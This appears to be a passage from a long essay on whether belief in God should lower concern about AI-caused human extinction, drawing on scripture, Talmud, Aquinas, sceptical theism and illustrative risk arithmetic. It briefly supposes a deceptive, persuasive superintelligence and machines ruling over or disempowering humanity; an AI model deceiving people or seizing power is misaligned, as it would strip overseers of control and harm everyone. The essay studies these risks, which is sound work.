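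The former Catholic who had compared foretold success to writing at gunpoint cited the creeds and scripture in reply. The creeds say that Christ will judge the living, Paul says that some people will still be alive when Christ returns, and Jesus says that the gates of Hades will not prevail against the church. He wrote that the obvious inference is that humanity will not go extinct before Christ returns. He added that if scripture's promises of protection mean anything, they must at least cover the species that God made in his own image.

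Wyg answered that theologians have many ways of reconciling an individual's freedom to fail with God's providence, and he was optimistic about extending them to the species. The critic rejected the comparison. Christians believe that individuals can be lost because scripture says so, and the philosophical problem is to explain how this can be true. Scripture does not say that humanity might die out before Christ's return, and several verses seem to rule it out. The critic therefore thought Wyg was trying to explain how something God had declared might turn out false, which made his difficulty scriptural before it was philosophical. The critic mentioned Judas, whose betrayal Jesus foretold, as a closer but inexact parallel. Wyg did not respond to this in the thread.

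Another commenter, an Anglo-Catholic, agreed with Wyg's conclusions but disliked his method. Wyg had presented them as what the nineteenth-century cardinal John Henry Newman called a development of doctrine. The commenter thought this approach allowed arbitrary changes and that Wyg would do better to argue from scripture. Wyg replied that Catholic theologians have to work hard to justify saying anything new, and that they generally accept Newman's framework.

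To keep his position, Wyg has to deny that the texts about living people describe a fixed event. He could treat them as a promised good that God may withdraw, as Jeremiah 18 allows. But then it is hard to see why Christ's return, which he says believers need not give up, should still be certain. He could also reinterpret "the living". Augustine allows in his *Enchiridion* that "the living and the dead" may mean the righteous and the unrighteous, so Christ could judge both with nobody alive on earth. That would reconcile Wyg's position with the creed but not with 1 Thessalonians, where Paul contrasts those who are left with those who have died.

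The critic has to deny that the promise is conditional in the way Jonah's threat was, but he can accept that human beings have the power to kill one another to the last person. He can say that they never will, just as the people on Paul's ship could have drowned but did not. He was arguing that Christianity cannot absorb the idea of human extinction and remain Christianity, and he did not tell anyone to stop worrying about AI.

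The critic has the better case on the texts. When Paul wrote "we who are alive", he seems to have expected to live until Christ's return, and he was wrong. Christians gave up the early date but still expected Christ to find people alive. A Christian who holds the traditional reading can therefore accept (2), at least until the return. A Jew or a Muslim can reach a similar conclusion from the coming of the Messiah or the signs of the Hour.

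### What the promises leave open

Nearly every promise cited so far would still hold if a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of the world's eight billion people. About 80 million would survive, perhaps a third of the number alive in Paul's day. They could sow and harvest, so the promise in Genesis 8:22 would be kept, and the earth would still be inhabited. If every religion lost the same proportion of its members, more than 20 million Christians would remain to continue the church, and about 150,000 Jews to await the Messiah. Christ would still have living people to judge.

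The promises would also be compatible with a far worse disaster, since humanity survived the flood through only the eight people of Noah's household. The prophecies that mention survivors include enormous losses. In Zechariah 13:8 two thirds of the people in the land perish. In Revelation 6:8 Death receives power to kill across a quarter of the earth, and in 9:18 plagues kill a third of mankind. Taken literally and one after the other, the two shares in Revelation come to half of humanity, or about four billion people today. Many Christians read these numbers as symbols or connect them with the Roman Empire, but the passages don't promise safety on any reading.

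The Bible does not support a literal reading of God's promise that Abraham's descendants would be as numerous as the stars, because in Deuteronomy 1:10 Moses tells the Israelites in the desert that they already are. Taken literally, the promise might seem to rule out a permanent collapse. Wyg suggests taking it this way, since there are at least two trillion galaxies. The Anglo-Catholic commenter put the number of stars at 300 billion trillion and inferred that Abraham's descendants would need an intergalactic empire, though he admitted that this was speculative.

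| Catastrophe caused by AI | Do the promises exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies before the foretold end | Yes, on the usual reading of the texts about the end. The covenant with Noah alone does not exclude it. |
| 99 per cent of people die | No |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | No, unless the promise to Abraham requires vast numbers of descendants |
| Machines rule over people for thousands of years | No |
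| Machines rule over people for ever | Yes, but only because the Messiah, Christ's return or the Hour would end their rule |

Permanent subjection to machines would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died of it. People might still farm, marry and pray, and every scriptural promise of survival would still be kept. God's promises do not rule out long subjection, since he tells Abraham in Genesis 15:13 that his descendants will be oppressed for four hundred years. The Talmud does record the opinion of Samuel, a third-century rabbi, that the messianic age will differ from the present only in ending Israel's subjection to foreign powers, but he gives no date for this. Machine rule that lasted until the end of history would be permanent in practice for anyone living under it.

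### AI as the foretold end

Some readers of prophecy reason instead that scripture foretells a terrible end, that AI seems to fit the description, and that the catastrophe is therefore coming and resistance is pointless. Preachers have said similar things about nuclear war.

AI can be made to fit an end-times story quite easily. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council in the United States, divides such stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, according to Thelot, researchers who solve the problem of controlling superintelligence perform the rescue, and the superintelligence, deceptive and persuasive, resembles the Antichrist. To complete the sequence, Thelot has to combine the optimists, who supply the utopia, with the pessimists, many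 of whom expect the story to stop at the threat to humanity's survival.

Thelot concludes that policymakers should give the warnings less weight, and lists more than 200 failed predictions of the end in support. Those failures, like the resemblance to religion, are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against anyone who is confident that AI is the end that scripture foretells. In 2011 the American broadcaster Harold Camping announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May, based on his own biblical calculations. Hays recalls that Camping's followers sold their homes, that some listeners attempted suicide, and that Camping then moved the end of the world to October.

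Wyg rejects the fatalistic reading, writing that to treat extinction by our own hand as the foretold catastrophe is little more than "a projection of human failure onto a diminished eschatological screen". As he understands Hays, the end will come only when humanity succeeds in doing what God wants, so believers should not expect it to rescue humanity from failure. This argument depends on Hays's view of when the end will come. Many Christians do not share that view, but they have other reasons for rejecting fatalism.

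A prophecy of disaster does not excuse the people who cause it. In Luke 17:1 Jesus says that occasions for sin are bound to come, but woe to anyone by whom they come. Someone convinced that AI was the foretold evil would have a strong reason not to build it. In Mark 13 Jesus foretells a disaster and tells people in Judea to flee to the mountains and pray that it does not happen in winter. He evidently thought that fleeing and praying could do some good.

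The story of Nineveh is even harder for the fatalist to explain. In the book of Jonah, the prophet announces that the city will fall in forty days and states no conditions. The king tells his people to fast and give up violence, because God may yet relent, and the city is spared. A Ninevite who had decided that it was pointless to resist a prophecy would have misunderstood this one, and the city might have fallen if everyone had agreed with him.

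2 Peter tells Christians to hasten the day of God through holiness and godliness, so it does not support a bolder fatalist who might want to speed up the catastrophe. It also says that the Lord is waiting because he does not want anyone to perish, and killing people before they have repented would defeat the purpose of the delay. Early Christians did disagree about whether to wish for the end. Tertullian says in one work that the church prays for the end to be delayed, and in another he complains about Christians who pray for this.

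## How far belief in God should lower the estimated risk

A believer who finds no promise of survival in scripture can still defend premise (2), that God will not let anything destroy humanity, by arguing from God's character. A perfectly good God loves human beings and has the power to save them, so surely he would not let a machine kill them all. The believer could instead claim only that extinction is much less likely if a good God exists. If the difference is large enough, the danger might be too small to worry about.

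### Why belief in God might lower the estimate

People who work on AI safety use "P(doom)" for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. In August 2025 Christ and Counterfactuals, a newsletter for Christians interested in effective altruism, published a guest post by the blogger Cold Button Issues titled "Is Your Atheism Inflating Your P(Doom)?" The question is fair, because people who assume that nobody governs history will overestimate the risk if God does govern it and wants humanity to survive.

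The usual estimates do leave God out. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The figure for extinction alone would presumably be lower. People who work on AI safety tend to give higher numbers. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when asked informally about the chance of extinction within ten years, they answered 10, 20, 50 and sometimes 99 per cent. Many of them probably chose the work because they thought the danger was great, so their answers don't represent experts in general. Hubinger's 10 per cent or more falls at the lower end of that range.

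*Christians and effective altruism*, the blogger Ozy Brennan's review of *All the Lives You Can Change*, an introduction to effective altruism for Christians, goes further than the guest post's title. Brennan, who does not believe in God, thinks that believers have much less reason to try to shape the far future, since secular people take on that task because they believe nobody else is looking after it. Christians also expect a world to come of infinite goodness, so for them the end of humanity as we know it would not destroy everything of value. Brennan suggests that Christians who work on AI should concentrate on other dangers, such as machines gradually taking power away from people.

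Ozy also argues that a Christian should expect AI to be easier to align. On a secular view, designers must pick one complicated set of goals from among many similar ones that would lead to disaster. If morality is a fact about the universe, the right goals differ from the others in a way a machine might discover. But a machine could discover what is right and not care. Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that human beings regularly know what is right and do something else, and in the Qur'an Iblis speaks with God himself and still refuses to bow to Adam. One reader told Ozy that a superintelligent AI might be a kind of Antichrist, as in C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*. Belief in spiritual evil could just as easily raise the estimated risk.

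Ozy's best argument concerns the value of precautions. The book suggests that God may save humanity through our actions, as he used Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery. Ozy replies that if God is definitely not going to let humanity die out, the "counterfactual impact" of work against extinction, meaning the difference it makes to the outcome, is "literally zero". This improves on the lazy argument, because Ozy can accept that God saves humanity through human effort and still hold that if one person stays at home, God will use another. Ozy adds that if possibly being God's tool were reason enough to do this work, it would equally justify becoming a surgeon in a rich country that already has plenty of them.

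If God is certain to secure human survival, Ozy is right that nobody's work makes survival more likely. The work could still affect how much harm people suffer along the way. Ozy mentions that God might bring about the collapse of civilisation because nothing else would stop an engineered pandemic from killing everyone. In the book of Esther, Mordecai warns the queen that if she keeps silent, help will come to the Jews from somewhere else, but she and her family will perish. He is sure of the rescue and still thinks her silence would be a disaster. Ozy's argument also requires that God will "definitely" prevent extinction, and that certainty is hard to derive from God's goodness alone.

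### The evils that God already permits

Riedener answers the appeal to providence by comparing extinction with road accidents. Even if every crash accords with God's will, he argues, Christians must still stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else, because nobody can use God's unfathomable reasons as a guide to driving. He sees no reason to treat extinction differently. Dominic Roser thinks that Christianity warrants giving up some control, and Riedener wonders whether Roser would let Christians check their brakes half as often as atheists. Riedener finds this halfway position unstable because he thinks that God's existence calls for either full caution or none.

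He is too quick here. Someone who is fairly confident that God will prevent a disaster can reasonably think it less likely without thinking it impossible. The brakes example works for another reason. If God sometimes prevents crashes, accident statistics already reflect it, so a driver who lowered the estimated risk further because of providence would be counting God's help twice. Nobody has statistics for extinction by AI, but the evidence forecasters use, such as how often engineers miss faults and companies cut corners, would also already reflect any help from God. To justify a further reduction, a believer has to explain why God would treat extinction differently from other disasters.

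Riedener considers two reasons why God might not allow human extinction. The first is that God made human beings in his own image and perhaps would not let that image disappear. The second is that Christ died to redeem humanity, which might seem futile if God let the species die out two thousand years later. Riedener replies that if all known misery is compatible with God's providence, it must at least be possible that he would allow extinction. A defender of the modest version of (2) can accept this and still think extinction improbable. But the known misery does count against confident claims about what a loving God would never allow, because so many of them have turned out to be wrong.

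Eliezer Yudkowsky, who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and lost his faith, describes such a claim in *Beyond the Reach of God*, an October 2008 essay. As a child he took it for granted that God would step in at some threshold of horror, though not for small things like fetching him a lemonade from the refrigerator. Few loving parents, after all, would let a car run over their toddler to teach self-reliance. He asks readers to imagine a universe that works like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules determine each step from the one before. Nothing in the rules stops a tyrant from torturing innocent people and living happily. Yudkowsky thinks that we live in a universe like this and that nothing in it forbids human extinction, although he once believed that extinction "was not allowed". He is writing mainly for atheists who have kept the feeling of protection after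 giving up God, and who trust democracy or technology never to lead to anything really bad.

Yudkowsky assumes that there is no God, so a believer can reject his conclusion. His example is harder to dismiss, because cars do run over toddlers. If there is a limit to what God will permit, it must lie beyond even the case Yudkowsky chose as an obvious one. Yudkowsky thinks the clearest example of a horror that God could not tolerate is the annihilation of a mind, but a believer in the resurrection does not think AGI could annihilate anyone's mind. Ozy's observation about the world to come therefore makes extinction less terrible for a believer than for an atheist, and for the same reason makes it easier to suppose that God would permit it.

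### Sceptical theism

Many philosophers who believe in God argue that we should not expect to see his reasons for permitting evils, even if he has good ones. Defenders of this view, called sceptical theism, use it to answer William Rowe's argument for atheism. Rowe imagined a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. He could find no good that would justify God in allowing this, and inferred that there is none. Perrine explains in *Skeptical Theism* that Stephen Wykstra called this a "noseeum" inference, after an insect too small to see. A doctor who drops a needle, looks at it and declares it free of bacteria makes the same mistake, because the needle would look clean either way. Michael Bergmann generalised the point, arguing that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of are representative of all there are.

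The inference from God's goodness to human survival is also a noseeum inference. The believer can find nothing that would justify God in letting AGI kill everyone, and infers that nothing would. If we understand too little of God's reasons to condemn him over the fawn, we also understand too little to predict what he will do about AGI. Sceptical theism therefore leaves the believer unable to say how likely God is to prevent extinction, though it does not imply that he would permit it, or even that he probably would.

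Critics think sceptical theism leads to wider scepticism. Jonback describes the objection that sceptical theists cannot justifiably assign any probability to the claim that God has not deceived us about reality, because for all they know he has a good reason to. Bergmann replies that we can know ordinary facts about the world without first ruling out such a deception. Perrine notes that this reply is less plausible for things people know only because God has told them. A promise that humanity will survive would be one of these. Maitzen, in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*, adds that if our ignorance prevents us from doubting God's goodness because of suffering, it should also prevent us from affirming it because of averted disasters. A sceptical theist therefore could not cite humanity's narrow escapes as evidence that God protects us.

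A believer might reject sceptical theism and claim to know roughly what a good God would permit. But then the suffering of children becomes evidence against such a God, which also weakens the assurance that depended on him. To avoid this, the believer needs a theodicy (an account of God's reasons for permitting the evils we know) that would not also justify his permitting extinction. The most promising theodicy is that suffering lets people develop their character. God would defeat that purpose if he let everyone die, which gives (2) some support. However, a believer who expects a resurrection can think that this development continues after death, so extinction might not defeat God's purpose.

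Other theodicies give less reason to lower the estimate. If God permits evils because he values human freedom, he may value it enough to let people destroy themselves. Wollen's *What The World's Best Christian Philosopher Can Teach Us About Effective Altruism* quotes Richard Swinburne on why God leaves us uncertain about the effects of our actions. Swinburne thinks that knowing them would make moral decisions too easy, and that people show true dedication by doing what is probably best even though it may achieve nothing. On this account, God has a reason not to let us know that humanity will survive. Even if he secretly guaranteed it, we couldn't rely on that guarantee.

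Some theists deny that God has any obligations to us, and so deny that a perfect God must have a justifying reason for each evil he permits. This completely answers the atheist's argument from evil, but it also means that believers cannot infer from God's perfection that he would prevent extinction.

### If whatever God permits is for the best

Sceptical theism may also seem to make precautions against AGI pointless. If God permits an evil only when he has a sufficient reason, then AGI will kill everyone only if God has a sufficient reason to let it, and perhaps people should not interfere. Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy raised this objection about ordinary evils in 2003. They thought it would be appalling to stand by for such a reason, and concluded that something must be wrong with sceptical theism. A believer who uses the argument to justify ignoring AI would also have to accept it as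 an excuse for not rescuing a child from a torturer.

Maitzen defends the objection with an analogy. A tribesman walks into a jungle field hospital and sees a stranger about to cut open his wife. He has heard that strangers sometimes save dying people by cutting them open, and that he should not expect to recognise such cases. Maitzen thinks that the tribesman is permitted to attack the surgeon but not obliged to, and that sceptical theists are in the same position when they see suffering they could prevent. If Maitzen is right, a sceptical theist is free to ignore the danger from AGI, which is close to what (5) claims.

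The analogy fits extinction poorly, because the tribesman has heard of people whom the strangers saved, but nobody knows of an extinction that benefited the species that died out. God's hidden purposes may also require that humanity survive and that people work to save it. Our ignorance of those purposes therefore gives believers no more reason to stand aside than to act, and they still have the ordinary reason to act, because extinction would kill billions of people.

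Perrine describes another reply, which David Anderson developed from a distinction Wykstra drew. God may permit an evil because it is necessary for some greater good, or because it is good for him to leave the evil possible. A parent might let a child do homework alone, at the risk of a bad mark, so that the child learns responsibility. The parent would still much prefer a good mark, and a child who reasoned that the bad mark must be for the best would have misunderstood. God might similarly leave the survival of the species in human hands because he values human responsibility, and this would give nobody a reason to let the species die out.

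Bergmann and Michael Rea also point out that believers can follow God's commands. Someone whom God has told to protect life can do so without knowing how everything will turn out. Critics answer that believers do not obey every command in their scriptures. They decide which ones come from God partly by asking what he would have reason to command, and Perrine observes that this looks much like a noseeum inference. Maitzen also denies that appealing to God's commands solves the sceptical theist's problem. But if believers cannot know what God commands, they also cannot know that he wants them to trust him and pray, so the objection would undermine premise (4) as well as the duty to take precautions.

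Philosophers still dispute whether sceptical theism leads to moral scepticism. Trakakis and Nagasawa (2004), in *Skeptical theism and moral skepticism*, replied to Almeida and Oppy that it need not lead to any objectionable form. *The Problem of Evil, Skeptical Theism and Moral Epistemology* (2021) argues that it threatens moral knowledge altogether, and Rea has complained that Maitzen and other critics mischaracterise the view. None of these positions gives a believer grounds for neglecting AI in particular, because sceptical theism either leaves our ordinary duties in place or weakens all of them, including the duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond.

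### The arithmetic

Someone who still thinks that God would probably prevent extinction can work out how much difference this makes. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that the risk of extinction from AI is 5 per cent if there is no God, that a believer is 95 per cent sure that God exists, and that the risk is ten times lower, 0.5 per cent, if he does. The overall risk is then:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.725%

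This is about one chance in 140, a little less than an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident. Americans wear seat belts to reduce that risk. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so a one-in-140 chance that all of them die means roughly 60 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide each year from all causes.

The tenfold reduction corresponds to being 90 per cent sure that God, if he exists, would prevent extinction, and assuming that the risk is otherwise the same as without him. If *r* is the risk without God, *p* the probability that God exists and *q* the probability that he would prevent extinction if he does, the overall risk is *r* × (1 − *pq*). The table keeps *r* at 5 per cent.

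| Probability that God exists (*p*) | Probability that he would prevent extinction (*q*) | Overall risk | Expected deaths today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5% | 415 million |
| 95% | 50% | 2.6% | 218 million |
| 95% | 90% | 0.7% | 60 million |
| 100% | 90% | 0.5% | 42 million |
| 95% | 100% | 0.25% | 21 million |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Some believers will object that being only 95 per cent sure that God exists is a failure of faith. But setting *p* at 100 per cent lowers the risk only from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent, because most of the remaining risk comes from doubt about what God would do. A sceptical theist who is 95 per cent sure that God exists has no grounds for choosing any value of *q*, so the risk could be anywhere between 0.25 and 5 per cent.

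A believer's estimate of the risk falls to zero only if they are completely certain both that God exists and that he would prevent extinction. Even bringing the expected number of deaths below one would require their combined doubt to be smaller than about one in 400 million. God's goodness cannot justify that much certainty. A Christian who accepts the traditional reading of the texts about Christ's return may put *q* very high for extinction before that day, but that confidence comes from a promise and is only as strong as the believer's reading of it.

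Believers should also be careful in choosing *q*. Swinburne remarks that because probabilities are so hard to assess, people easily persuade themselves to take a chance when the safer course demands more of them. A Christian engineer who wants to keep building powerful AI systems has a motive for setting *q* at 99 per cent.

Whatever value a believer chooses, the reduction applies only to the risk of extinction. If God exists, he permitted the Black Death and the 1918 influenza, each of which killed tens of millions of people, so belief in him gives little reason to lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

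## Which kinds of worry trust in God forbids

A believer who accepts that the danger is real may still think it wrong to worry, because scripture tells people who trust God not to. Much of the appeal of premise (4), that trust, prayer and obedience are the proper answer to danger, comes from such texts. If trust excludes worry, and only worried people take precautions, then trust seems to exclude precautions too. This reasoning fails if the texts condemn anxiety but not concern. However, the biblical writers often used one word for both, so readers have to judge from each passage which one the writer meant.

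### One Greek word

In Matthew 6:25–34 Jesus tells his disciples not to be anxious about what they will eat, drink or wear. Paul uses the same Greek verb, *merimnaō*, in Philippians 4:6, where he tells the Christians in Philippi to be anxious about nothing and to bring their requests to God. Someone who knew only these passages could reasonably conclude that Christians should never worry about the future.

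Yet Paul himself counts his daily anxiety for all the churches among the hardships of his work (2 Corinthians 11:28), using *merimna*, the noun from which the verb *merimnaō* comes. Neely, in the short Bible study *The Difference Between “Concern” and “Anxiety”*, finds another example in Philippians. Two chapters before Paul tells his readers to be anxious about nothing, he writes that he has nobody else like Timothy, who will genuinely be concerned for their welfare, and he uses *merimnaō* in both places. He is unlikely to have wanted them to give up a quality he had praised in Timothy.

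Jesus objects to worry that forgets God and achieves nothing. He says that God already knows what the disciples need, and he asks whether any of them can add an hour to their life by being anxious. Paul's anxiety for the churches, by contrast, made him write letters and travel. Jesus's reasons are a better guide to which worry is forbidden than whether the worry is about oneself or other people. That distinction fits most of the examples, but the parents in Jesus's audience were presumably worried about their children's food as well as their own.

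Jesus also promises food and clothing to those who seek God's kingdom first. But Paul, in the verse just before he mentions his anxiety for the churches, says that he has often gone hungry and cold. He evidently did not think that trust in God would prevent every hardship. Jesus ends the passage by saying that each day has enough trouble of its own, so the calm he asks for must be possible in the middle of trouble.

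Christians disagree about whether anxious people are sinning. A writer for the Boone Center at Pepperdine University, a Christian university in California, finds no suggestion in Philippians that they are, and reads its verse on anxiety as a prescription, with prayer as the medicine. John Flavel, a seventeenth-century Puritan, was stricter. According to the preface to a modern edition of his *Triumphing over Sinful Fear*, he regarded natural fear as part of human nature and necessary for survival, but thought it became sinful when it came from "unbelief, and an unworthy distrust of God". Flavel judged fear by its source, so even a very frightened person may not be sinning. Mark writes that Jesus was deeply distressed in Gethsemane on the night before his death, and Christians do not accuse him of distrusting God.

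### Aquinas on care for the future

The Latin Bible uses *sollicitudo* for Paul's anxiety and a word from the same root for the anxiety Jesus forbids, so Aquinas had to explain when solicitude, as his English translators call it, is wrong. He does so in New Advent's *Question 55. Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*. As the title suggests, he thinks bad solicitude looks like prudence, so people can easily confuse the two.

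Aquinas defines solicitude as an earnest effort to obtain something, which the fear of failure makes more earnest. In article 6 he says that solicitude about the things of this life is blameworthy when people treat those things as their ultimate purpose, pursue them so hard that they neglect spiritual things, or fear that they will lack what they need if they do what they ought to do. A shopkeeper who gives false weight because he is afraid of going hungry is at fault in the last way. An honest shopkeeper may be just as afraid, but the dishonest one's fear is wrong because it keeps him from doing his duty.

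In Article 7, CCEL's *Whether we should be solicitous about the future?*, an objector points out that Proverbs praises the ant for storing food in summer, and that prudence consists mainly of foresight. Aquinas agrees with both points, but replies that each season has its own solicitude, so a farmer should think about the crops in summer and the vintage in autumn. A farmer who is anxious about the vintage in summer takes on the next season's burden early, and Aquinas thinks this is what Jesus forbids when he says not to be anxious about tomorrow. Aquinas also cites, from Augustine, the Christians in Acts who prepared for a famine before it came.

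Even if AGI is still far off, this does not mean that worry about it can wait until it is close, because the right season for a precaution depends on how long the precaution takes. A wine-grower who first thinks about barrels on the day of the harvest will lose the wine. Nobody could take precautions after a machine had killed everyone, so people who want to test and restrain such machines have to learn how before anyone builds one.

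### The frightened disciple and the careless host

In tractate Berakhot 60a, Rabbi Ishmael son of Rabbi Yose notices that a disciple walking behind him in Jerusalem is afraid. "You are a sinner," he says, quoting Isaiah 33:14, "The sinners in Zion are afraid." The disciple answers with Proverbs 28:14, "Happy is the man who always fears." Rabbi Ishmael replies that this verse is about words of Torah. The rabbis took this to mean the scholar's fear of forgetting his learning. In a similar story there, Yehuda bar Natan sighs and Rav Hamnuna asks whether he wants to bring suffering on himself, citing Job's statement that what he feared came upon him.

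The English translation on Sefaria adds that one must trust in God in everything else, but this is the translator's explanation and is not in the Aramaic. Even without it, Rabbi Ishmael seems to leave little room for fear about anything except Torah.

Rabbi Yohanan applies the same verse quite differently in tractate Gittin 55b. He quotes "Happy is the man who always fears" and adds that Jerusalem was destroyed on account of Kamtza and bar Kamtza. In the story, available in English in the Posen Library's *Kamtza and bar Kamtza*, a man sends his servant to invite his friend Kamtza to a feast, and the servant mistakenly brings his enemy, bar Kamtza. Bar Kamtza offers to pay for the entire feast, but the host throws him out, and the rabbis at the table say nothing. Bar Kamtza then tells the Roman emperor that the Jews have rebelled and proposes testing them by sending an offering to the Temple.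 On the way, he gives the calf a blemish that disqualifies it under Jewish rules but not Roman ones.

The sages consider sacrificing the blemished animal anyway, to keep the peace. Rabbi Zechariah ben Avkolas objects that people will conclude that blemished animals are acceptable. They consider killing bar Kamtza, and he objects that people will conclude that blemishing an offering carries the death penalty. So they do nothing, and the Romans destroy the Temple. Rabbi Yohanan blames the destruction on Rabbi Zechariah's humility. Rabbi Zechariah was worrying, but about misunderstandings of the law while the country was in danger of war.

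The medieval commentators explained how the verse could apply to both stories. Rashi, writing in eleventh-century France, takes the man who always fears to be someone who looks ahead to the harm his own action might cause. The later Tosafists say that the people of Jerusalem relied on their prosperity when they shamed bar Kamtza and should have feared disaster, unlike a man who is frightened for nothing. Ohr Somayach's *Gittin 51*, a summary from a Jerusalem yeshiva, accordingly says that the disciple in Berakhot had no discernible reason to be afraid. The Tosafists' Hebrew verb for "relied" shares a root with *bitachon*. People who trust only their good fortune can therefore feel as secure as those who trust God.

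Rabbi Ishmael and Rabbi Yohanan may simply have disagreed, and the commentators may have reconciled their views. But the rabbis who praised trust also required people to avoid danger, so some such distinction is necessary. In Jewish Link's *Clarifying Five Points About The Kamtza and Bar Kamtza Incident*, Rabbi Haim Jachter separates fear that leads to proper precautions from stress that immobilises. He recommends fear when we control the situation, such as when driving a car, and trust when we do not.

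Moses Hayyim Luzzatto, an eighteenth-century Italian rabbi, gave a different rule in *The Path of the Just* (also translated by Sefaria), which is to guard against harm that is likely and known. He calls exposing oneself to danger recklessness, not trust, but he also calls it foolish to take so many precautions that one neglects study and worship. The clever man of Proverbs 22:3, Luzzatto observes, hides from the evil he sees, not from every evil that might come. The lazy man of Proverbs 26:13 says that there is a lion in the street, and Luzzatto thinks that the man's laziness causes his fear, rather than the reverse.

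Luzzatto's passage is the best support I know in the Jewish sources for ignoring extinction from AGI, a danger nobody has ever seen. It is hard to reconcile with the story in Gittin, because no guest at the feast could see a war coming. The two passages fit together if Luzzatto is speaking about harm that might befall us and Rashi about harm we might cause. It makes sense to be more careful about harm to others. Always checking your mirrors for cyclists is sensible, even though never leaving home for fear of bad drivers is foolish.

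### What trust expects

These texts condemn fear that comes from distrust, serves no purpose or keeps people from their duty, but none of them condemns concern. A defender of premise (4) could still argue that trust, properly understood, leaves nothing to be concerned about, though that argument depends on what trust is.

The classic Jewish account of trust in God is the Gate of Trust in *Duties of the Heart*, by Bahya ibn Paquda, an eleventh-century philosopher in Muslim Spain. He defines trust as the peace of mind of someone who relies on another to do what is good and right for him. Bahya writes that someone who trusts God does not fear other people, because he knows that no created being can help or harm him (Sefaria). The definition lets the person we trust decide what is good, so a patient can trust her surgeon without expecting to avoid pain.

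Other writers promise more to those who trust in God. *Menorat HaMaor*, a medieval work of ethics available on Sefaria, teaches that someone who trusts in God will have his wishes fulfilled and be blessed. Menachem Mendel Schneerson, the twentieth-century leader of the Lubavitch Hasidim, held that a person who trusts should be certain of a good he will be able to see and recognise, and that the trust itself makes him deserve it. In his JNS article on AI, Rabbi Pinchas Goldschmidt extends this confidence in a good outcome from the individual to the course of world history. Such confidence has a precedent in Berakhot 60a, just before the story of the frightened disciple, where Hillel hears a scream as he approaches the city and says he is confident that it does not come from his house.

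In *Faith and Trust*, Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (d. 1953), known as the Hazon Ish, calls it an old mistake to think that whenever the future could go well or badly, trust means being sure it will go well. He replies that nobody knows God's judgements, so nobody can be sure of the future unless a prophecy has settled it. For him, trust is the belief that nothing happens by chance and that everything comes from God. On this view, a Jew who believes the prophecy that the Messiah will come may be sure that some people will survive, but this certainty comes from the prophecy, not from trust.

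In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, al-Ghazali distinguishes three degrees of trust in God (*tawakkul*). In the lowest, a person relies on God as a client relies on a skilled and sympathetic advocate. In the next, he is like an infant who knows only its mother and cries for her. In the highest, he is like a corpse in the hands of the person washing it, and does not even ask for anything. The client still makes plans, because he follows his advocate's instructions and brings documents to court. Al-Ghazali also argues in the book that God has arranged the world as well as it could possibly be arranged, including its poverty and sickness. So the believer he describes trusts God's judgement without expecting to be given what he wants.

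Christian writers on risk tend to find their security beyond this life. Compelling Truth's *Should Christians be scared of AI?* tells believers that they can never be eternally lost, but concedes that great harm may lie ahead. It quotes Psalm 56, where David says, "When I am afraid, I put my trust in you", which implies that a person can be afraid and trust God at the same time. Donovan (2016), in *Finding security in the 'risk society'*, likewise describes Christians as "at ease with the future, without being fatalistic", because they are ultimately safe. She reports that when a volcano began erupting on Montserrat in 1995, a few people resisted evacuation because they thought God would protect them, but most, led by their pastors, listened to the scientists, whom they thought God had sent.

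The islanders who stayed expected a particular outcome, and premise (4) makes precautions unnecessary only if it includes the same expectation. Someone who trusts as the Hazon Ish did is in much the same position as Calvin's believer, who knows that everything comes from God but not what God has decreed. Neither has a reason to take fewer precautions. Someone who is sure that AGI will not kill everyone has a reason to skip precautions against extinction, but being sure of that is the same as accepting premise (2).

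The believer whom al-Ghazali compares to a corpse seems to be an exception, because he expects nothing and does nothing. If everyone should trust like that, precautions would be wrong whatever the outcome. But al-Ghazali thought this state rare and brief, and compared it to the pallor of a frightened man, which soon passes. A corpse also cannot obey commandments, and premise (4) requires obedience as well as trust. People who agree about what trust means can still disagree about how much effort an ordinary believer should make.

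### C. S. Lewis and the atomic bomb

People often quote the Christian writer C. S. Lewis to anyone who worries about AI. In "On Living in an Atomic Age" (1948), he says that we should live as people did when the plague came to London almost every year, or as we already do in an age of cancer and motor accidents. His readers would all die someday even without the bomb. If it comes, he wants us to be doing "sensible and human things", such as praying, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts with friends. He adds that bombs may break our bodies but need not dominate our minds.

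Lewis anticipates the reply that the bomb is different because it could destroy all of civilisation. He answers that, according to science, the universe will run down and all life will end anyway. If nature is all there is, the bomb only hastens a certain end. If there is something beyond nature, human beings belong partly to another world, and survival is not their highest good. He thinks survival is worth having only by honourable and merciful means, and that the people most likely to save civilisation are those who care more about something else.

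Lewis makes a strong case against dread. His case is weaker on extinction, since an end in billions of years leaves room for a great many lives that an end in this century would prevent. It also does not show that people should leave the danger alone. Londoners no longer live with yearly plague, and motor accidents kill fewer people per mile than they did in 1948, because some people did more than carry on as before. Lewis was writing for readers who could do almost nothing about the bomb, and his advice suits them. But his list of sensible things to do includes working, and for someone who builds bombs or AI systems, the work may be the source of the danger.

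### Three believers

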